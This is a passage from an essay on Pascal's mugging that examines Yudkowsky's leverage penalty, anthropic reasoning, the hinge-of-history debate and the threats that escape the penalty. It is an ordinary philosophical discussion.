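So the physicist's problem remains for any theory with consequences on this scale, but he draws the wrong conclusion from it. He has enormous leverage only if the equations are true, his descendants will use them to create a googolplex people, and he is one of the early humans who come before those people. The penalty makes it improbable that all three are true, and he can avoid the penalty by giving up any one of these beliefs.

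The equations are the worst one to give up, because the evidence supports them. If they shorten the best description of the telescope data by 1,000 bits, rejecting them divides the probability of his theory by 2^1000. If it takes 100 bits to specify an obstacle that will stop anyone from ever building the computers, adding that obstacle divides the probability by only 2^100 and also removes the leverage. An agent with both the complexity penalty and the leverage penalty would therefore accept the equations and expect something to prevent the computers from being built. It could also accept the whole story about the future and conclude that it is one of the people hallucinating an early life.

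This agent predicts the same result as the colleague for every experiment on dark energy, so it is no worse at physics, but its decisions differ. Suppose a civilisation can either spend its matter now, on 10^80 centuries of life, or save it to build the dark-energy computers. The agent would always choose to spend the matter now. Even if engineers tested a prototype and ruled out one obstacle after another, the agent would keep inferring new ones.

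This is a defect, because although disbelief is reasonable when the only evidence is a stranger's word, it is much less so when the evidence is a tested machine. However, the defect appears only when the stakes are far beyond the figure of 10^80 that Yudkowsky takes from the known universe.

### Simulated ancestors and deluded people

Even at 10^80, the rule allows vast influence only if experiences like ours are rare, and our descendants might make them common by simulating their ancestors. Yudkowsky considers a future with 10^20 simulated copies of an early human's experience for every original. Someone with that experience then has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of being the original, so the average amount at stake falls from 10^80 centuries of life to 10^60. He calls this dilution and notes that a person's influence may still be large afterwards. He adds that with stakes of only 10^80, the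 penalty doesn't force anyone to believe in the simulations.

In the most extreme case, dilution has the full effect that the penalty would have had. A future of 10^80 centuries has room for 10^69 copies of a human history of 10^11 lifetimes. If our descendants used all of it for such copies, the chance of being an original would be about 10^-69, and the average amount at stake would be 10^11 centuries, or one century for each of the 10^11 people in a history.

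*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a reason to expect simulations to focus on important periods. Historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants would probably be most interested in the time that mattered most. A person who seems to live at that time is therefore more likely to be in a simulation, where the future is probably short and preventing extinction matters less. MacAskill is reluctant to draw this conclusion and finds it more plausible that the arguments for our importance are weaker than they look.

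Other people discount their own influence by arguing that anyone who thinks he is important should regard himself as an indistinguishable member of a large class of people who wrongly think the same. Yudkowsky objects that nobody could ever get out of this class, because each new piece of evidence might be a further delusion. Such a person accepts a prior of, say, one in a million without question, but doubts any evidence that could overcome it. He ends up as a Muggle without ever assigning a probability like one in a googolplex. By the same reasoning, he should doubt that he lives on Earth, since early humans are so rare and privileged.

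The comparison with living on Earth answers the argument for the first 226 bits, because hardly anyone hallucinates an entire life. It is less convincing for the other 23, because many people have wrongly believed that the fate of the world depended on them. If a hundred people are wrong about this for every one who is right, someone who believes it has, without further evidence, about a 1 per cent chance of being right. But that is an ordinary probability, which better evidence can raise, and it reduces the expected stakes only by a factor of a hundred.

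### The most influential time

Philosophers have debated a similar prior outside mugging cases. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", the few centuries in which humanity will either survive its greatest dangers or not. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, examines the more precise claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures a person's influence by how much expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it.

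MacAskill sets his prior using the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which the chance of being among the m most influential of n people is m/n. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the top million is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Overcoming that prior would take 60 bits of evidence.

Like Yudkowsky, MacAskill treats himself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and his prior of being the most influential of them shrinks in proportion to their number. But he ranks people by influence, whereas the leverage penalty depends on how many fates each person decides. Someone must be the most influential person ever, even in a world where nobody decides more than ten fates. MacAskill also takes the vast population as given and asks only who in it has the most influence.

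He also differs in concluding that an altruist should invest for later people if they will have better opportunities, since money that earns 5 per cent a year grows 17,000-fold in two centuries. His 2019 post allows that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the most influential time could be enough to justify working on extinction risks, so he doesn't say that the low prior cancels the stakes.

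Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a tiny prior, like the results of Yudkowsky's coin tosses, but anyone who looks through the pack will believe what they see. If the cards are in perfect order, though, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when, as here, a reasonably plausible alternative would explain why it seems true.

MacAskill finds it fishy that we seem to live at the most important time, because biased reasoning would give the same impression. People notice the events around them more than those of other centuries. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, told his ruler that theirs was the one moment in ten thousand ages. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A randomised trial that just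 reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. He doubts that informal arguments about the future deserve much more weight than that.

One of MacAskill's own arguments shows that this comparison understates how strong the evidence from ordinary observation can be. He argues that today's economic growth can't last, because at 2 per cent a year, in 10,000 years the economy would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He says that anyone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the most influential time being a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 per cent chance to our living in the most influential 10,000 years. If a trillion people live in those years, a random person out of a trillion trillion has one chance in a trillion of being among them. Knowing the growth rate, which is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky gets from looking around a room, therefore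 raises the probability by a factor of about 10^11.

MacAskill's doubts are stronger when he compares us with people in the next few centuries, who will also live in this unusual period and will know more than we do. He argues that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that we now reject, so we should want him to have passed his money on to us. We should expect our successors to want the same of us. But someone can have vast influence without having the most. If a successor had influence over 10^80 centuries of life, a person with a thousandth of that influence would still exceed the leverage penalty's limit, so this part of the dispute hardly affects the penalty.

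### Should the prior decline over time?

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied to MacAskill's 2019 post that the argument depends mostly on its uniform prior, which is the wrong one. An event such as extinction or the permanent fixing of humanity's values can't happen later if it happens early, so its probability should decline over time. Ord applied Laplace's 1/(n + 2) rule. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure time in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with another standard prior.

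MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first person a 1/2 chance of being the strongest ever, even if he knew billions would follow. With three people, the rule's probabilities add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the strongest. Ord said he wouldn't use the rule for qualities like strength when the total population is fixed. He also granted that it would have predicted a decisive event long before now, which counts against it. But he thought MacAskill's prior was too extreme, because it left almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in during the next century.

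Ord has the better argument about extinction, since a prior about who ranks highest shouldn't settle whether a disaster will happen. But as one commenter noticed, this doesn't make vast influence probable. Ord's prior makes high influence likely if the future is short, but if 2^k times as many people will live as have lived so far, the chance of high influence is only about 2^-k. Ord replied that the size of larger futures makes up for their lower probability. On this kind of prior, each tenfold increase in the possible population adds the same amount to the expected number of future people, so the total is infinite.

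Without a complexity penalty, a leverage penalty of 1/N has the same problem. If the population can't exceed 10^100, Ord's reasoning gives an expected total of only about 200 times the number of people who have lived so far. If the limit is a googolplex, the expected total is more than 10^100 times that number. A declining prior therefore works well for ordinary futures but isn't enough on its own to deal with the mugger's numbers.

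Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed the subject. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity may die out, but MacAskill's claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If we knew it would survive, preventing extinction this century wouldn't be urgent. Without that assumption, the prior has to be an average over all the populations that might exist. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people from now on, so this possibility alone contributes one in 77,000 to the average. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

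Nearly all of this increase comes from worlds in which nobody follows us, so it doesn't make us more likely to have influence over a vast number of actual people. But the last generation might have been able to prevent its own extinction, in which case the existence of everyone who could have followed depended on that generation. Yudkowsky's count of deciders places no limit on this kind of power, because it includes only people who actually exist.

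### Importance as evidence of extinction

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) covers this kind of power and comes closest to the leverage penalty. It defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference that any act available to her could make to the value of human history. Someone who could have prevented extinction is therefore important even if extinction happens. Suppose 10 billion people, including us, have our level of importance, whether humans total 100 billion or 100 trillion. Under SSA, the chance of being one of them is one in ten if the total is smaller and one in ten thousand if it is larger. If a person was 95 per cent confident of the larger total, her confidence falls to about 2 per cent when she learns that she is important. Mogensen says she can avoid this conclusion by becoming much less confident that she can affect the long-run future.

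His argument exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's calculation. You can tell by looking around a room that you are an early human, but not whether 10^80 centuries of life will follow, because you would see the same room if humanity were about to die out. Under SSA, the Doomsday argument lowers the odds of a vast future relative to a short one by a factor of about 10^69. Only evidence about the future itself could offset that. We can see through telescopes that the galaxies are there, but no observation favours our reaching them by 10^69 to 1. An agent that follows SSA can therefore be sure that it is an early human and still be almost certain that no vast future will follow.

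The effect is much milder in Gwern's climate case. If the total number of people is either 100 billion or 1.1 trillion, someone who was 90 per cent confident of the larger total would become only about 45 per cent confident, which is gloomier but far from odds of a trillion to one.

The agent could avoid the problem by leaving future people out of its reference class. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, an online post, says that it is reasonable to think of yourself as typical of everyone who has lived so far, but not of everyone who will ever live, since that would take knowledge of events that haven't happened. But an agent doesn't need that knowledge, because it can average over possible futures. A mugger could also get around the penalty by promising to create his victims next year, since the narrower class would protect the agent only against threats to people who already exist.

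The self-indication assumption (SIA), which MacAskill accepts, is another way out because it cancels the Doomsday argument. But MacAskill and Mogensen both think a question about importance remains. Suppose the total number of people is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and a woman knows her place in the order of births but not which 10 billion people are important. Each total includes exactly one person with her place, so SIA favours neither. If the important people could be anywhere in the order, her chance of being important is one in ten with the smaller total and one in ten thousand with the larger. Learning that she is important therefore lowers the odds of the larger total by a factor of a thousand, even under SIA.

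This works only if her place in the order is unrelated to her importance. But the usual reasons for thinking that our time matters are that we live early, on a single planet, and while technology is changing quickly, which suggests that the two are related. If the important people must be among the first 100 billion whatever the total, her chance of being one of them is one in ten either way, and finding out whether she is one shouldn't change her estimate of the total. So SIA does let an agent believe in a vast future that depends on early humans.

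But SIA also raises the probability of futures full of simulated ancestors, because they contain more people who could be the agent. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million credence that its descendants will run 10^20 copies of every early life, and otherwise expects no copies. SIA multiplies the odds of the future with copies by about 10^20, so the agent becomes almost certain that it is a copy. The expected stakes are still about 10^66 centuries of life, so the agent would keep working to protect the future while believing that it almost certainly has no influence over it.

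## Which threats escape the penalty?

The leverage penalty works only if the victims are people the listener might have been. A mugger can therefore try to raise the stakes without adding any such people.

### One victim with a very long life

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagined an ordinary-looking man who claims on television to be an avatar of the Dark Lords of the Matrix. He says he will shut down the simulation in a few months, then give an enormous number of years of happiness to viewers who send him $5 and as many years of pain to everyone else. The commenter pointed out that the threat doesn't involve a large number of people, so nothing makes its probability as small as one divided by the number of years.

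A leverage penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't limit this threat, because each viewer decides only his own fate, and everyone in the world can do that at once. Only the complexity penalty remains, and it is too small to offset a googolplex of years.

A reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, proposed counting something other than people. The story involves few people but a great many "life-centuries", and causal nodes have to produce all those moments of thought. The penalty could therefore be based on either centuries of life or nodes in the causal graph.

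The original counting argument also works with centuries of life in place of people. If at most 100 decisions settle how any one century of life goes, the average century can't contain decisions about more than 100 others. If someone will live for a googolplex centuries and settles in the first how the rest will go, only one century in a googolplex contains that decision. The prior probability of being in such a century is therefore at most about 100 in a googolplex.

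This works only if the agent reasons as if it might have been at any moment of anyone's life, including later moments of its own. Another commenter tested the idea with a kidnapper who has an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and who threatens to keep his victim on board for 3↑↑↑3 years. Someone answered that if the threat were true, the victim would be very unlikely to find himself at the beginning of those years, so finding himself there is overwhelming evidence against it. Someone else wasn't sure that the Doomsday argument applies to different times in one person's life, since Yudkowsky in 2013 remembers being Yudkowsky in 2012 but not the other way round.

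The doubt is reasonable, but memory isn't the best reason for it, because the Doomsday argument applies to people even though they know roughly where they come in the order of births. A better reason is that everyone who lives for a googolplex centuries lives through the first one, so a person in his first century has seen nothing that a long life would make unlikely. His position is improbable only if the random draw picks a moment rather than a person.

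Drawing moments also penalizes the hypothesis that a drug greatly extends many people's lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived for about 100 years each, a total of 10^13 years, and that a new drug might give each of the 8 billion people now alive another billion years. If the drug works, the total rises to about 8 × 10^18 years, and finding oneself in the time before the drug becomes about 800,000 times less probable. An agent that began with even odds on the drug working would need trial results with a likelihood ratio of about 800,000 to 1 in its favor to return to even odds. If only one person could take the drug, the total and the odds would hardly change.

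In the television threat, the viewer lives for the same number of years whether he pays or not, so the discount applies whatever he decides. In the spaceship threat, the kidnapper's victim lives for 3↑↑↑3 years only if he refuses. As with the listener in Yudkowsky's 2007 threat, the discount therefore applies only to the extent that he expects to refuse. A discount that depends on this expectation protects an evidential agent but hardly ever a causal one.

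One commenter tried to dismiss the spaceship without drawing moments. For the ship to last 3↑↑↑3 years, its chance of breaking down in any year must be about 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and to know that the universe will last that long, someone must have measured physical constants to a similar precision. The commenter gave each claim a prior of about 1/3↑↑↑3. This is a good argument against the ship, because a ship with one chance in 10^30 of failing each year will last about 10^30 years on average, which the complexity penalty can handle. The argument is much weaker against a Matrix Lord, since the laws of his universe might not allow errors. "It never fails" is a shorter description than most failure rates, and a universe can last 3↑↑↑3 years without anyone measuring its constants.

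The finite size of the victim's brain might also limit the stakes. Another commenter noted that a human brain has only about 10^10 neurons, so most of 3↑↑↑3 people would have to be duplicates, and he wasn't sure that he cared much about duplicates. A single victim's experiences would also repeat. If each neuron is either firing or not, a brain has about 10^(3 × 10^9) possible states, so a victim who lives long enough must repeat some of them. If repeated pain doesn't count, the stakes stop growing once every state has occurred. But the complexity penalty alone would offset even that number of moments only if the hypothesis were 10 billion bits long, and the mugger can promise to keep enlarging the victim's mind.

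### Pigs and paperclips

The same discussion included an objection that Michael Vassar had raised in 2007 in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. Instead of killing 3↑↑↑↑3 humans, the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, which would be worse if utilities are additive. Yudkowsky replied that Vassar had made his brain "asplode".

In the two-world model, an honest Lord's world again has a prior of 10^-30, and the ordinary world has 10^11 people, of whom 1,000 hear the story from liars. The Lord's world now contains N pigs and 10^11 people, one of whom hears the threat. If only people belong to the reference class, the pigs don't make the listener's position any rarer, so the expected number of pigs at stake is N × 10^-33, which grows without limit as N increases. If pigs also belong to the class and the ordinary world has few other animals, the expected number is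 10^-22, however many pigs the Lord threatens to create.

Someone who worries about the pigs has a reason to include them in the class, because they matter to him only if they can suffer, and a creature that can suffer has a point of view he might have had. But suppose the class contains every sentient creature, and that these creatures outnumber humans a billion to one if insects are sentient. An agent that began with even odds on whether insects are sentient could then conclude, merely from being human, that the odds are about a billion to one against. Few biologists would accept an agent's being human as evidence about whether insects are sentient.

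One commenter proposed a victim that matters morally but isn't in the same reference class as humans. He vaguely remembered that putting all observers in one class leads to bizarre conclusions, but couldn't reconstruct why. A second commenter could think of only one reason to restrict the class, the intuition that it should contain only sentient beings, although a being without feelings should still be able to reason about its situation. The second commenter also suggested that if someone can create 3↑↑↑3 units of value using things that aren't sentient, other people probably can too, so nobody has much more influence than anyone else. This would make the problem worse, because the agent would have no reason to think such influence improbable, and the stakes would be as large as before.

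A machine that reasons without caring about anyone's feelings is a harder case than the pigs. The forum's standard example is Clippy, a hypothetical artificial intelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone asked how the penalty would work if Clippy were the only agent of its kind and a mugger offered it 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips. He argued that Pascal's mugging doesn't depend on the listener and the victims both being people, so the solution can't rely on that fact.

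A leverage penalty that counts people does not apply to an offer of 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips, because paperclips are not observers. The offer keeps its original prior probability, so the expected number of paperclips grows with the number promised.

Another participant suggested that Clippy could measure its success as a share of the paperclips that could possibly exist. If that number is P, an offer of N paperclips is impossible when P is less than N, and otherwise it is worth N/P, which is never more than 1. The offer's expected value therefore can't exceed the probability that at least N paperclips are possible. This stops the mugger by giving Clippy a bounded utility function rather than by making leverage improbable. It also distorts ordinary choices, because one paperclip is worth 10^-20 if 10^20 are possible and 10^-80 if 10^80 are. Clippy would therefore make most of its decisions as if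 very few paperclips could exist.

### Counting causes instead of observers

Counting causal nodes handles Clippy more directly, because a world with N paperclips contains at least N events. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described how to do the calculation. Each program gets its usual weight of 2^-K, divided equally among the t steps it runs before stopping. An agent then adds up the shares of the n steps that correspond to an observer with the agent's evidence, so the program's weight for that agent is 2^-K × n/t.

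A program that produces N paperclips needs at least N steps. If one step corresponds to Clippy hearing the offer, the program's weight is at most 2^-K/N, so its weight multiplied by N paperclips is at most 2^-K. The calculation is the same for N pigs or N years of pain, so the agent no longer has to decide whether it could have been a pig.

The commenter also listed some unwelcome results. An observer whose thoughts take more steps to compute counts for more than one whose thoughts take fewer. A universe gets more weight when a larger share of its steps belongs to observers like us, which favours universes full of computers simulating us over mostly empty ones like ours. It also favours universes in which civilisations never leave their home planets or repeatedly fall back to the Stone Age. The rule does avoid supporting the Presumptuous Philosopher, since it doesn't make a universe more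 probable just for being large.

Dividing by t also brings back the penalty on running time, and with it Yudkowsky's worry that astronomers would favor the hypothesis that the stars are a painted backdrop. Suppose ours is the only inhabited planet among 10^22 stars. A universe with all those stars takes roughly 10^22 times as many steps to run as one with only the Sun and a painted sky, and both have the same number of observers. The penalty therefore reduces the relative weight of the real-stars hypothesis by a factor of 10^22, or about 73 bits. A convincing painted sky probably takes more than 73 bits to describe, so astronomers may still favor real stars. But if the empty part of the universe were large enough, the penalty would exceed those extra bits and they would favor the painted sky.

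A deeper difficulty is that most causal nodes aren't observers. A person can suppose he might have been someone else, but it is much harder to make sense of an agent supposing it might have been a collision between two atoms in a paperclip. Counting nodes therefore makes the penalty apply to more threats but removes much of the original reason for accepting it.

A penalty based on nodes still misses some threats. Another commenter asked about a mugger who offers a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. If brain activity increases in proportion to the intensity of pleasure, this moment needs about 3↑↑↑3 times as many nodes, and the penalty applies. But a machine might need far fewer nodes if it stored the intensity of its pleasure as a number. It could write a googolplex in about 3.3 × 10^100 binary digits, or in a few symbols if its memory allows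 up-arrow notation. A mugger who offers or threatens a change in utility without saying what it consists of can avoid the penalty in the same way.

| The mugger's threat or offer | Counting people | Counting moments of experience | Counting causal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N people die | Penalty applies | Penalty applies | Penalty applies |
| One person suffers for N years | Escapes | Penalty applies | Penalty applies |
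| N pigs suffer | Escapes | Applies if the class includes pigs | Penalty applies |
| N paperclips | Escapes | Escapes | Penalty applies |
| One moment, N times as intense | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes if intensity is a stored number |

One participant looked for a way to create 3↑↑↑3 units of value without creating that many people. The only one he could think of was to make one human life 3↑↑↑3 times better without making it longer, and he thought the human mind probably couldn't hold that much value. Another admitted that the argument for the penalty fails if anyone finds such a way.

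It is very plausible that human experience has a maximum intensity, since nobody has any reason to think that a brain can feel a googolplex times worse than it does in a fire. But an agent that gives even a 2^-400 chance to unlimited intensity is still vulnerable to these threats. To be safe, it needs a utility function that limits how much any one moment or node can matter. This is weaker than requiring bounded utility, because the agent can still care about every additional person without limit.

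### The same offer in many simulations

A commenter who called the penalty a kludge proposed a threat that doesn't depend on an unusual kind of victim. In it, a Matrix Lord runs a huge number of simulations of human civilisation, one after another, and makes the same offer to a few people in each. For $5, he will keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. The commenter estimated that perhaps one node in a billion would have this much influence. That share doesn't shrink as the number of specks grows, so he concluded that the penalty doesn't apply.

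Repeating a mugging doesn't change the share of deciders if each decider has his own victims. If a thousand simulations each have one decider and a million victims, there are a thousand deciders and a billion victims in total, so the share is still about one in a million. The commenter's version is different because the victims overlap. Each simulation comes after many others, so many earlier listeners have made a decision about it.

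Suppose each simulation contains a billion people, one of whom hears the offer, and each offer covers the next thousand simulations. After the first thousand, every simulation receives one speck for each of the previous thousand listeners who refused. If each offer instead covers a googolplex simulations, later simulations must each be able to receive a googolplex specks. But a person who lives for 80 years and gets a speck in the eye every second receives only about 2.5 × 10^9, so a billion people can receive only about 2.5 × 10^18.

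Each speck has one decider, so the average person in a finite series can decide at most 2.5 × 10^9 specks. If one person in a billion has leverage, each of them can control at most 2.5 × 10^18. The Lord could therefore keep his promise of a googolplex specks only to far fewer than one person in a billion, and that share falls as the promise grows, as in Hanson's argument. With the same figures as in the two-world model, a listener who follows SSA should expect at most about 2.5 × 10^-13 specks to be at stake.

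The Lord could avoid this limit by letting everyone decide about the same speck. Suppose each simulation contains only one speck, which stays out of the person's eye if any of the previous googolplex listeners paid. If none of them paid, each can truthfully say that his $5 would have prevented a googolplex specks. One person in a billion then has this influence. Yudkowsky's count allows this because it limits the number of people who are almost solely responsible for an event, and here a googolplex people share responsibility for every speck.

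This version escapes the penalty, but paying is still a bad bargain. If each listener has even one chance in a trillion of paying, independently of the others, someone among the previous googolplex has almost certainly paid already, and another $5 changes nothing. If instead the listeners all reason alike and make the same choice, paying costs $5 in each simulation and prevents one speck in each. A listener can think that a googolplex specks depend on him only if he is practically certain that none of the others will pay, while treating his own choice as open. A causal agent could believe this, but it would need a very odd view of people in exactly its position.

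Under SIA, a world with R simulations also gets R times as much weight, because each simulation contains another person who could be the listener. As with a single mugger, the agent then needs equally large ordinary worlds full of liars to justify refusing.

### Endless populations

The limit on deciders comes from dividing by the number of people in the world, which makes sense only if that number is finite. Suppose every parent has a thousand children and decides all their fates. In a finite world, the last generation has no children and makes up about 99.9 per cent of everyone who ever lives, so only about one person in a thousand decides a thousand fates. If the generations never end, everyone does, although each fate still has only one decider. The result is the same if each parent has a googolplex children instead of a thousand.

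*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects to Hanson's solution on the grounds that, if there are infinitely many people, everybody could affect X others, whatever X is. Scientists have proposed infinite universes several times and logic can't rule them out, so Gwern asks whether a theory of rationality should depend on what cosmologists currently think.

Yudkowsky states his limit for finite causal graphs and suggests that if the problems arise only with infinity, "maybe it's infinity that has the problem". When the commenter with the television threat mentioned that simulators might get unlimited computing power, the reply was that infinity makes "my calculations break down and cry".

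There is a fair case for setting infinite worlds aside. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare gets an infinite total in most of them, and saving a googolplex lives doesn't make that total any larger. Ordinary expected utility theory therefore can't settle how to respond to a mugger in an infinite world, or any other question there, so it is hardly a flaw in the leverage penalty that it can't either.

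A theorist can set infinite worlds aside more easily than an agent can, because an agent has to give them some probability. If it chooses zero, no astronomical discovery will ever change its mind. Someone in the 2013 discussion proposed that the probability of affecting n people should be 1/n plus the probability that there are infinitely many people. This overstates the probability, since an infinite population doesn't by itself give anyone leverage. The second term should be the probability of an infinite world in which people like the agent do have leverage over n others. Even if that probability is only 2^-400, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the penalty stops working.

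The infinite universes that cosmologists usually have in mind are less of a problem than the endless family. They look much the same everywhere, and influence in them takes time to travel. If no decision affects anyone more than a billion light years away, the inhabitants of a cube of space a trillion light years across can affect only people inside the cube or within a billion light years of its surface. That outer layer adds only about 0.6 per cent to the volume, so the count of deciders works almost exactly as it does in a finite world, and a larger cube can make the error as small as needed. This method fails for the endless family because, wherever the count stops, nearly everyone counted is in the last generation.

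Yudkowsky also mentions the possibility of dividing a finite amount of weight among infinitely many nodes. In the endless family, each generation could have half the total weight of the one before, shared equally among its members. A parent's thousand children would then together count for half as much as the parent, and each child for one two-thousandth as much. If the agent's concern for people follows these weights, no parent's decision is worth more than half a parent's life, and the sum over all generations is finite. But parents who accepted this would have to care two thousand times less about each child than about themselves, only because the children come later and are more numerous.

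## Is the penalty a justified belief or a patch?

Nobody has found evidence that each generation is half as real as the one before. The only reason to choose those weights is that they make a sum finite, and critics suspect that the leverage penalty has the same fault. On the usual view of rational choice, an agent first works out what is probable and then decides what to do. A patient who concludes that he is healthy because he doesn't want an operation reverses this order, and so does someone who lowers a probability because he dislikes the decision it leads to.

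### The bomb and the atmosphere

Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in 2007, shortly before Hanson's comment. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* had written that he would worry if someone demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill one person. He would worry very slightly less if the threat were to kill ten people, and roughly ten times less if it were to kill a thousand. He would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that the chance that a threat is genuine falls faster than the harm grows.

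Yudkowsky answered with his example of the physicists and the atomic bomb. Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere depended on how much heat the burning air would produce and how fast that heat would escape, and the number of deaths affected neither. He added that physics has no rule against small events having large effects, and gave the example of the first molecule that copied itself in the ancient seas.

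This reply doesn't defeat the leverage penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. An asteroid that nobody can deflect gets no penalty, however many people it would kill. A Matrix Lord's offer to give N people a slightly better breakfast gets the same penalty as a threat to torture them. The penalty is also consistent with the existence of a first replicator, which any history of life must have. It implies only that a molecule picked at random is very unlikely to be it.

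The bomb is a harder test, because a few physicists really could decide the fate of about two billion people. Suppose they first gave ignition a one-in-a-million chance. A crude penalty that divided the probability of any hypothesis by the number of lives it put in the agent's hands would have lowered this to one in 2 × 10^15, and they could have gone ahead without calculating anything.

Hanson's argument doesn't support the crude penalty. If ten people out of two billion face the decision, the chance of being one of them is one in 200 million whether or not air can burn, so being at the test site is no evidence about the air. The mugger's story is different because, if true, it adds N people to the world and so makes the listener's position rarer. If the physicists also counted everyone who might live after them, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) would make ignition more probable, by the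 Doomsday argument, a conclusion that is hard to accept as nuclear physics but isn't wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, and the second leaves his case more open to the charge that the penalty is a patch. The first is Hanson's, that leverage is rare. The second is that without some such penalty the agent's expected utilities don't converge. Here he infers what the agent should believe from what the decision rule needs. The failure to converge might just as well show that the utilities are wrong, or that agents shouldn't multiply utilities by probabilities at all. *Against Expected Utility*, an online essay, takes this last view and calls changes to the probabilities or the utilities "hacks".

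Hanson's argument for the penalty doesn't involve utilities. Someone who cared nothing for the victims and only wanted to bet on whether the mugger was honest would have the same grounds for accepting it. The argument is therefore a reason for belief, although it depends on the disputed assumption that an agent should reason as if it might have been anyone.

### A world in which the penalty would be true

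Yudkowsky also asked what the world would have to be like for the combined complexity and leverage penalties to give the true frequencies. The two penalties have such different origins that they might contradict each other. Describing a possible world that fits both would show that they don't.

Yudkowsky's answer starts from cosmologist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. He supposes that universes can have different amounts of reality. A universe whose shortest program is K bits long gets a share of 2^-K, and each of its causal elements, the events that make up its history, gets an equal part of that share.

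For example, a universe with a 3-bit program gets a share of 1/8. If it contains four events, each gets 1/32. A universe with a 5-bit program gets 1/32, and if it contains a thousand events, each gets 1/32,000. If one event in the larger universe decides how all thousand turn out, its share multiplied by the number of events it controls is 1/32, the share of the whole universe. With a googolplex events, the product would still be 1/32. In this multiverse, "one in a googolplex" would be the actual fraction of a universe's reality that belongs to someone in the listener's position.

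Yudkowsky finds this "not entirely implausible" because quantum mechanics has something similar. A quantity called amplitude flows between possible configurations of the world, and the Born rule converts it into probabilities that total 1 across the possible results of a measurement. He says the rest of the multiverse may have to work the same way.

Almost everything else in the picture is speculative, and Yudkowsky calls the substance "magical reality fluid" so that he won't mistake a name for an explanation. Nobody has observed another mathematical universe or measured how real one is. Dividing a program's share equally among its events requires a fact about what counts as one event, and it fails for programs that produce infinitely many. He would have to exclude those programs or divide their share another way. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language.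 An agent can choose a language for its own prior by convention, but if the shares are facts about the world, one language has to be correct, and he doesn't say which.

The picture answers the worry about contradiction, at least for finite universes, because it gives one arrangement that fits both penalties. But consistency is a low standard, which even the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop meets. Yudkowsky allows that an agent's uncertainty may need to have this structure even if the world doesn't, which makes the penalty look more like a requirement of good reasoning than a discovery about reality. He called the whole proposal recent and weak, and changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

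### Discounting people instead of beliefs

Before Hanson's comment, Wei Dai had suggested leaving the agent's beliefs alone and changing how much each person counts. He began with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement splits the universe into branches of unequal weight. Someone who is about to measure a photon cares more about what happens to him in the heavier branch. Dai proposed that an altruist should care about other people in the same way, giving a person less weight the more bits it takes to describe that person's universe and find him in it.

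If each bit of a person's address halves their weight, the weights of everyone in a universe can't add up to more than the universe's own weight, however many people it contains. The location penalty failed because a listener can have a short address. Dai's discount applies to the victims, so the listener's address doesn't affect their total weight. If one victim has a short address, less weight is left for the others.

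Dai's agent also avoids the problem Pascal's Muggle has. When the sky opens, it can follow the evidence and believe everything the Matrix Lord says, including the number of victims, and still refuse to pay because each victim counts for very little when there are so many. But it has to accept that a person's suffering matters less in a larger universe.

Yudkowsky asked whether the value of his existence was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai said it was, but that everyone else's value shrinks by the same factor, so this doesn't change any decisions. Yudkowsky then asked whether he could make himself more valuable by building a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him, so that a simple program could find him. Dai admitted that this was a more serious problem, but replied that the arrow would also raise the value of everyone nearby by almost the same factor.

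This reply isn't enough, because the arrow would still favour one neighbourhood over the rest of the world. If it made the people of one city 20 bits easier to locate, each would count about a million times as much as before. An agent that wanted to increase total happiness might then do better to build arrows over happy cities than to help people in unhappy ones.

Yudkowsky doubted that the discount made moral sense, "however convenient it might be as a patch to this particular problem". Dai answered that it was more than a patch, because expected utilities don't converge without some discount, and the only question was which discount to use. Yudkowsky gave nearly the same argument for his own penalty six years later. Dai also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on muggings. Under a complicated enough interpretation, the motions of atoms in a rock can represent the thoughts of a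 mind. Dai asked why we ignore such minds, if not because we discount them for complexity. Most people would say that the rock has no mind rather than one of negligible weight, but the example gives the discount a use outside muggings. Dai said that the discount gives intuitive results in many cases but not all, and that the whole approach might be wrong.

### Mennen's case for bounded utility

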